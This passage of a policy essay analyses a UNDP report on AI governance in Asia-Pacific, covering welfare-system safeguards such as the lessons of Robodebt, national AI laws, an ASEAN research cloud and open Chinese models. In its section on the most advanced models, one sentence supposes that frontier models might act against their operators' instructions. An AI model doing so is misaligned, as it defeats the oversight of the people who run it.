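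Tucker and Clement do not fully resolve this tension. They want communities to be able to refuse AI-driven government processes that offer them no net benefit, but they also suggest that universal registration could require more effort to "involuntarily register" remote or indigenous people. Their better answer is that access to services should not depend on how much data the state has collected about someone, so a person can still get a pension or a loan through a human official.

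A dashboard needs only totals, such as the share of women in a province who have no digital identity. A statistics office can estimate these from an anonymous sample, so a government could start the dashboard without waiting for a nationwide system of linked records. A lender or a benefits office does need a file on a named person, and that person should be able to see who has opened it, as Singapore's MyInfo platform allows.

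The dashboard and the governance bodies do no better on the five questions than the other tasks in Schellekens's timetable, because they have deadlines but no responsible agency or budget. The inclusion targets are more promising, because voters and auditors can check progress against a number in a national plan.

### Seven principles and the rules under them

Schellekens groups seven principles for AI policy under three aims. To put people first, governments should judge AI by its effect on human development, design for equity and give people a collective voice. To govern innovation responsibly, they should assess risks, keep rules proportionate to them, and insist on transparency and accountability. To build future-ready systems, they should pursue sustainability and resilience, and support competition and open ecosystems.

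Few governments would object to any of these, so the safeguards for each sector matter more:

| Sector | Main safeguards | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Privacy, human judgement, a way to seek redress | Accuracy, access, waiting times |
| Finance | Fair lending, explanations, appeals, human oversight | Access, prices, complaints, unequal effects on groups |
| Public services | Disclosure, several languages, human involvement | Processing times, errors and appeals |
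| Security and justice | Due process, strict limits on use | Errors and overturned decisions |

The main report, too, calls for ways to appeal decisions that AI has influenced, according to *AI and inequality*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of such safeguards. From 2016, an automated system misjudged welfare recipients' incomes and demanded money they did not owe. Aneja, Gupta and John report that it wrongly collected A$746 million from 381,000 people, some of whom died by suicide. A proportionate assessment should have placed the scheme in the highest risk class, because even a small error rate would hurt many people with no savings.

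Human review might not have been enough to stop it. The same three authors describe how officials tend to defer to automated advice because anyone who overrules it can expect the blame if things go wrong. Reviewers therefore need time, access to the evidence and protection when they disagree with the automated advice. Appeals can also fail to protect people. In the Indian state of Telangana, an automated eligibility system reportedly excluded vulnerable households, some of which had no recourse, and neither the state nor the company that owned the technology published its code or any verifiable evidence that it worked. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative than the number filed, since a low number may mean either that the system is accurate or that people don't know their case was decided automatically.

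Liang and colleagues propose checking AI systems in three stages. Officials would assess a system's effects on vulnerable groups before launch, monitor its decisions and step in when needed while it runs, and give people a clear way to complain afterwards. These checks would probably have stopped Robodebt earlier, provided someone had the power to switch it off.

Governments have the most influence before they sign a contract. Aneja, Gupta and John want them to buy only models whose results people can understand, and to demand details of the training data and error rates. They would leave suppliers to work out whether this is technically possible. That is optimistic, because the supplier of a large language model may be able to offer only a plausible story about how the model reached an answer, and a ministry with few experts might accept it. For decisions on benefits, a simple set of published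 rules would often be better.

Schellekens also wants procurement to prevent vendor lock-in. A contract could require the supplier to return all data in a common format, allow outside audits and help move the service to a competitor. Such terms are easy to get before signing but very hard to get afterwards. According to UNDP, technology reporter Katie Silver warned at the launch that foreign models become "structurally embedded" in national systems.

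### Laws in South Korea, Japan, Viet Nam and Thailand

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires human oversight of high-impact systems and labels on AI-generated content, as Tucker and Clement describe. This is close to Schellekens's advice on proportionality and transparency, but the penalties are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

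Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but it relies on companies to cooperate. Viet Nam passed an AI law in December 2025, the month UNDP launched its report, and the law took effect in March 2026. Like the Korean act, it places heavier duties on riskier systems.

Thai officials have proposed a royal decree that would classify AI services by risk and require high-risk ones to register. Tucker and Clement call the decree a draft in their text but list it as "Implemented 2023" in their table. The text is right, since Thai officials published the decree as a draft in 2022 and were still consulting on the principles of an AI law in 2025. The source cited for the table entry is a 2025 article whose title describes Thailand's AI law as "at a Crossroads". The table also lists the Korean act as "Implemented 2024", although it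 gives January 2026 as the start of enforcement, so Tucker and Clement seem to use "implemented" loosely.

Tucker and Clement mainly criticize the region's regulatory frameworks for not specifically addressing algorithmic exclusion. A company might therefore label its products, keep a human in charge and still use a model that works badly for rural women, because nobody has checked whom the data leave out. Their survey includes South Korea and Japan but not Viet Nam's later law.

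### Binding rules now or later

Aneja, Gupta and John argue for firm rules early. Without them, citizens have fewer ways to challenge a harmful decision, and officials may take the blame for a fault in the system's design. Delay also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a ministry that has rebuilt its services around a bad system cannot easily remove it. The public may support such rules. Liang and colleagues cite a ten-country survey in which only 28 per cent of people knew about gender bias in AI, but after learning about it, 66 per cent thought governments should regulate AI for gender fairness.

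The case for lighter rules is that a law needs people who can enforce it. Aneja, Gupta and John themselves worry that states are regulating technologies "they scarcely understand". A small country with strict registration rules and two inspectors might lose a useful medical scanner without stopping any harmful system. According to UNDP, Saksil Segkhonthod of Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency described a "risk-based, pro-innovation" approach at the launch, with sector regulators providing guidance. Singapore tests generative AI in a sandbox, a controlled setting where developers and regulators can find faults before they affect the public.

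Schellekens takes a middle position, with procurement and data rules in the first year but no enforcement of refined regulation until years three to five. That timetable is reasonable for a shopping assistant but too slow for welfare and policing, where people cannot switch to another provider. A government can immediately order its own agencies, without a general AI law, to give reasons for decisions, hear appeals and suspend any system that makes too many errors. It could then take longer over rules for private companies.

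Such an order would also answer more of the five questions. Schellekens gives dates for regulation and useful things to measure, but no acceptable error rate, budget for inspectors or penalty. Even the Korean act answers only some of the questions. It sets a date and a fine, but the fine is too small to worry a large company.

### The most advanced models

Schellekens's action tables contain no measures specifically for the most capable AI models, which might help attackers break into computer networks or might act against their operators' instructions. According to UNDP, Schellekens said at the launch that some people consider AI an existential risk while others think it will solve humanity's problems, and that UNDP wanted a course "somewhere between the hysteria and the hype".

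This emphasis makes sense because most governments in the region do not oversee a company that builds such models, and they have few specialists to spare. If a poor country's only AI expert spends the year on rogue superintelligence, nobody will check the welfare system for wrongful benefit decisions. Those decisions are already hurting people, and officials know how to prevent many of them.

But the midpoint between two opinions isn't necessarily correct, and calling one of them hysteria doesn't refute it. A country can also be harmed by a model it neither built nor bought. Liang and colleagues warn that storing large amounts of public data in central government platforms makes those platforms more vulnerable to foreign attackers. Schellekens advises lower-capacity countries to build digital identity and payment systems, which would give them more to lose in such an attack. UNDP does warn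 that misuse of generative AI may account for over 40 per cent of AI-related data breaches by 2027, but that share doesn't indicate how many breaches there will be.

Lower-capacity countries cannot test the most advanced models themselves, but they can keep secure offline copies of their records and make sure that local offices can still pay benefits when the central system is down. These measures would help after an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary power cut.

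## Regional cooperation and how other regional agendas compare

Few countries in the region can afford to build and run AI systems alone. In the Brookings article, Schellekens therefore advises countries to treat compute, data and base models as regional public goods, which several countries pay for and use together. Base models are large general models that others adapt for particular tasks. He suggests an ASEAN-wide cloud for AI research and a South Asian project to build large language models for local languages. Sharing would give more people access, make countries less dependent on a few large technology companies, and let them bargain as a group.

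Economists use "public good" more strictly, for something that nobody can stop others from using and that doesn't run out as more people use it. A language model that anyone can download comes close, but compute does not, because chips training a Thai model can't train a Lao one at the same time. Governments can share a model by publishing it, but to share chips they have to agree on who may use them and for how long.

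### A research cloud for ASEAN

At least one of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would have to host the machines. Singapore has the engineers, but its data centres already used about 9 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to the climate paper in UNDP's background volume. Malaysia has more land, but its south has too little water for the data centres that companies have already applied to build there. The members could instead rent computing time together from commercial cloud companies. That would fit Gill's advice to use several foreign suppliers, and the governments might get a better price than each would get alone.

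They would also have to divide the cost. Under the ASEAN Charter, members pay equal shares of the secretariat's running costs. If they applied that rule to a research cloud, Timor-Leste would pay as much as Singapore. Shares based on national income would be fairer, but the richer members might then want more of the computing time. Awarding time purely on scientific merit would probably favour them too, since they have more researchers. A reasonable compromise would be to give each country a fixed quota and award the rest on merit.

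Outside money may be hard to find. Fulcrum's *Operationalising the AEC Strategic Plan 2026-2030* calls financing a "formidable hurdle" for ASEAN's current economic plan, because member states and foreign partners may hesitate to fund ambitious new projects.

A Lao hospital that wanted to send patients' scans to a cloud in Malaysia would also need a legal basis for the transfer. ASEAN made some progress on this in January 2026, when its digital ministers endorsed a framework on cross-border cloud computing with common principles for hosting and protecting data, as TechNode Global reports. The framework would make a shared cloud easier to run, but someone would still have to build or rent one. Researchers would also need data in compatible formats. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from a regional economic research institute, identifies a lack of interoperable datasets as an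 obstacle to cross-border work and counts only six ASEAN members with explicit AI strategies.

ASEAN's own timetable suggests that cooperation between countries on hard levers will take longer than the one to two years given in Schellekens's slides. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026), an outline by Japan's trade promotion agency, lists "large-scale infrastructure partnerships" among the initiatives that will continue beyond 2030.

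### Language models for South Asia

India already has AI systems that work in local languages. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI provides voice services in Hindi, English and other languages for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and its system runs on the identity authority's own infrastructure to keep the data private. But this is a national service, whereas Schellekens has in mind models that several countries would develop together.

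The closest example of a regional model is SEA-LION, a family of free models for South-East Asian languages published by AI Singapore, a government-funded programme. Singapore pays for the models and its neighbours can download them, which avoids the common problem of each country waiting for another to pay for a public good. India could do the same for South Asia, though its neighbours would have little say over which languages came first.

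A joint project across South Asia would be harder. The region's intergovernmental body, SAARC, held no leaders' summit for more than a decade after 2014, largely because of hostility between India and Pakistan. Projects between two countries look more realistic, since India shares Bengali with Bangladesh and Tamil with Sri Lanka. Each pair could split the cost of training a model and publish it for everyone.

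Data-transfer law would matter less here than for a medical cloud, because much of the training material would be books and broadcasts. But the partners would need permission from authors and communities. Schellekens warns in his slides that AI developers often use indigenous knowledge without the consent of the people it comes from and without benefiting them.

### The Mekong network and the old masterplan

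In their paper on human security, Zhou and Zhu describe a regional arrangement that has lasted, the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network, which Cambodia, China, Lao PDR, Myanmar, Thailand and Viet Nam set up in 2001. Its members share data on infectious diseases, follow common protocols, respond jointly to outbreaks and train specialists. Zhou and Zhu think it works because the six countries cooperate closely where they all clearly benefit and keep their sovereignty in everything else.

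The network is a better precedent for sharing data than for sharing compute. If Thailand reports an outbreak near the border, Lao officials can use the warning at once, and Thailand loses nothing by sharing it. But when a Thai laboratory uses a shared computer, a Lao laboratory gains nothing. Governments that want to start small could therefore share data on diseases, floods or crop pests, which they could later use to train models.

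Zhou and Zhu are less encouraging about the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, which set common goals and technical standards for 2021 to 2025. They write that the lack of a dedicated regional body to implement it affected progress, as did members' unequal readiness, differing regulations and cybersecurity risks. According to JETRO, ASEAN still carried out 82 approved projects under the plan, a respectable number, but one that doesn't show whether the poorer members caught up.

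### ASEAN's guides, plan and treaty

ASEAN's instruments range from voluntary guides to a binding treaty. Its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which it has since expanded to cover generative AI, offers voluntary advice to companies and governments. ASEAN also has a Responsible AI Roadmap and an AI Safety Network. The network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*.

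ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the new masterplan in Hanoi on 16 January 2026. Its eight desired outcomes include rural broadband, digital government, cybersecurity, greener data centres and training for gig workers. Members are to build skills, agree on compatible systems and run pilots from 2026 to 2028, then extend what works over the following two years. In the foreword, ASEAN (2026) describes the plan as a flexible framework for voluntary cooperation that does not seek to impose obligations on members. It adds that foreign partners can use the plan's "aspirational targets" when deciding what to fund.

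The declaration the ministers adopted at the same meeting is no firmer. The National University of Singapore's record of ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) lists its entry into force as "Not Applicable". Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration* notes that the ministers undertook to share best practices on AI infrastructure, which is a much weaker commitment than sharing the infrastructure itself.

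ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is the group's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy. Members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in 2023, and it takes effect 180 days later, in mid-May 2027. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the first projects could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but his examples did not include AI.

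The agreement lets countries that are ready start a project while others join later. This stops one reluctant government from holding up the rest, but it could also produce the divergence UNDP warns about. If Singapore and Malaysia let data flow between them first, their companies will have a head start over those in Lao PDR. ASEAN has tried to narrow this gap before, but Fulcrum finds that the Initiative for ASEAN Integration has had limited success in helping Cambodia, Lao PDR and Myanmar catch up, despite more than two decades of work plans.

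### APEC and the development banks

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes both the United States and China, endorsed an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at its 2025 leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. The initiative promotes growth through AI innovation, training to spread the benefits, and private investment in infrastructure. It is voluntary, like most of APEC's work. APEC may be a good place for American and Chinese officials to compare rules, but it is unlikely to own a shared computer because the two countries are rivals.

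The Asian Development Bank devoted its 2025 policy report to digital transformation, but its loans may matter more to UNDP's proposal than its advice, because the proposal needs funding for equipment. The World Bank also lends, but its advice on AI gives less support to a regional cloud, since Gill favours cheap tools that suit local conditions over large data centres.

| Agenda | Main aim | Legal force | Compute | Who pays |
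|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP | Prevent wider gaps between countries | Advice | Shared regionally, alongside local data centres | Governments and partners, in no stated shares |
| ASEAN masterplan | An integrated digital community | Voluntary | Better cloud and data centres; large partnerships continue after 2030 | Members and foreign partners |
| ASEAN agreement | Digital trade and growth | Binding | Rules on data flows | Governments, with business involvement |
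| APEC initiative | Growth and wider benefits | Voluntary | Investment in members' infrastructure | Mainly private investors |
| World Bank | Growth through practical AI | Advice, but loan contracts bind | Cloud services from several suppliers | Governments, sometimes with loans |

All these organisations want both growth and inclusion, so their aims differ less than the table suggests, but they would judge the results differently. According to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN concludes negotiations for landmark digital economy pact* (2026), supporters of the ASEAN agreement hope for a digital economy of $2 trillion by 2030, compared with about $1 trillion on current trends. ASEAN could reach $2 trillion even if its poorest members gained almost nothing, which UNDP would have to count as a failure.

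The target of $2 trillion by 2030 also looks unrealistic. Cepeda cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company that estimates the region's digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and forecasts that it will pass $1 trillion only by 2035. It would have to grow by about half every year from 2026 to meet the target. The two forecasts may define the digital economy differently, which is a good reason for governments to agree on a definition before they claim to have met the target.

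### Which agenda is most concrete

Schellekens's proposal for shared compute is among the vaguest when judged by the five questions. He wants higher-capacity countries to build regional public goods, but his slides and article give only a rough timetable, with no lead country, budget or measure of success.

The masterplan does better because ASEAN's digital officials are responsible for it, and it has two dated phases and a chapter on metrics. ASEAN also monitors digital trends, although the ASEAN Secretariat's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026), published in July, uses data from before October 2025. But the plan does not commit governments to act, and it relies on members and partners to offer funding. The APEC initiative has the same weakness.

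Only the Digital Economy Framework Agreement creates obligations for all its members, and it has a firm start date. A government would breach the treaty if it broke a binding rule, but it could stay out of optional projects without doing so. The agreement therefore puts the least pressure on the countries that are furthest behind.

The World Bank's general advice also leaves most of the five questions open, but the Bank usually settles them in its loan contracts. Each contract names the borrower, the amount and the schedule, and the Bank can stop paying if the borrower breaks the terms. If ASEAN governments are serious about a research cloud, they could ask a development bank to finance it for the first few members that want to join. They would then have to agree on the shares and the access rules before anyone bought chips.

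### Free models from China

UNDP calls cooperation on open models "essential" on the report's web page. In 2026 many companies obtained such models without any regional scheme, by downloading them from Chinese developers. The Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise (described in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The evidence concerns American companies, but a ministry with a small budget should find these reasons at least as persuasive.

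These models weaken the case for spending public money on a new base model for the region. Adapting an existing one would be cheaper, as AI Singapore did when it built a 2025 version of SEA-LION on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case for sharing data remains strong, since a free model is of limited use to a nurse who speaks a language it barely covers. Users also need compute to adapt and run the model, although far less than training one from scratch would take.

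Free Chinese models also carry a risk of dependence. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for later open-source exports. So a government could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but it couldn't be sure of getting the next one. The House chairs raised a different concern, that the models are a security risk and would take years to remove later.

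A sensible government would keep its own copy of any model it relied on and design its services so that it could switch to another, but it would still depend on foreign hardware. The Asia-Europe Institute at the University of Malaya similarly argues that the region needs to ask who builds and controls the infrastructure behind ASEAN's new masterplan.

Governments could also test these models together. A small country can't easily check whether a downloaded model gives dangerous medical advice in Khmer or contains a security flaw, but it can read another country's test results. Any number of countries can use the same results, while time on a shared computer is limited. ASEAN's AI Safety Network could publish the results for all eleven members, which would probably cost much less than a research cloud.

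### What UNDP did next

UNDP has promoted the report in several countries. Ramla Khalidi, its representative in Viet Nam, launched it there on 1 December 2025, the day before the Bangkok event. In her speech, *Viet Nam launch of the Regional Human Development Report* (Khalidi, 2025), she called for inclusive policies, targeted investment and responsible governance but did not mention shared compute or regional models. In UNDP's press release, its representative in Indonesia urged countries to plan water, energy and food together as AI's demands grow. *UNDP: AI may widen inequality*, an article in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune, reported a release of the report on 18 March 2026.

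None of these events committed a government to anything. Viet Nam's AI law came too soon after the launch for the report to have influenced it much. Papua New Guinea's draft strategy resembles UNDP's advice, but many organisations give the same advice. A budget or law that adopted one of the report's more distinctive ideas, such as the exclusion dashboard, would be better evidence of influence.

UNDP's *Regional programme document for Asia and the Pacific (2026-2029)*, dated June 2025, predates the report. The programme treats digital and AI transformation as one of three "accelerators", alongside gender equality and sustainable finance. It commits UNDP to helping countries test and extend digital public infrastructure, strengthen safeguards and close gaps in access. UNDP names ASEAN, APEC and the Asian Development Bank among its partners, so it could take the idea of a shared cloud to the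 organisations most likely to host or finance one.

The programme is more concrete than Schellekens's roadmap. UNDP's regional director is accountable for it, it runs for four years, and staff will track measures such as internet use among women and men in towns and villages. But its funds are small. Its first outcome covers jobs and social protection as well as digital skills. For all of this, UNDP budgets $3 million from its regular resources, enough to buy about 15,000 school laptops at the price Peru paid, and has to find a larger sum elsewhere.
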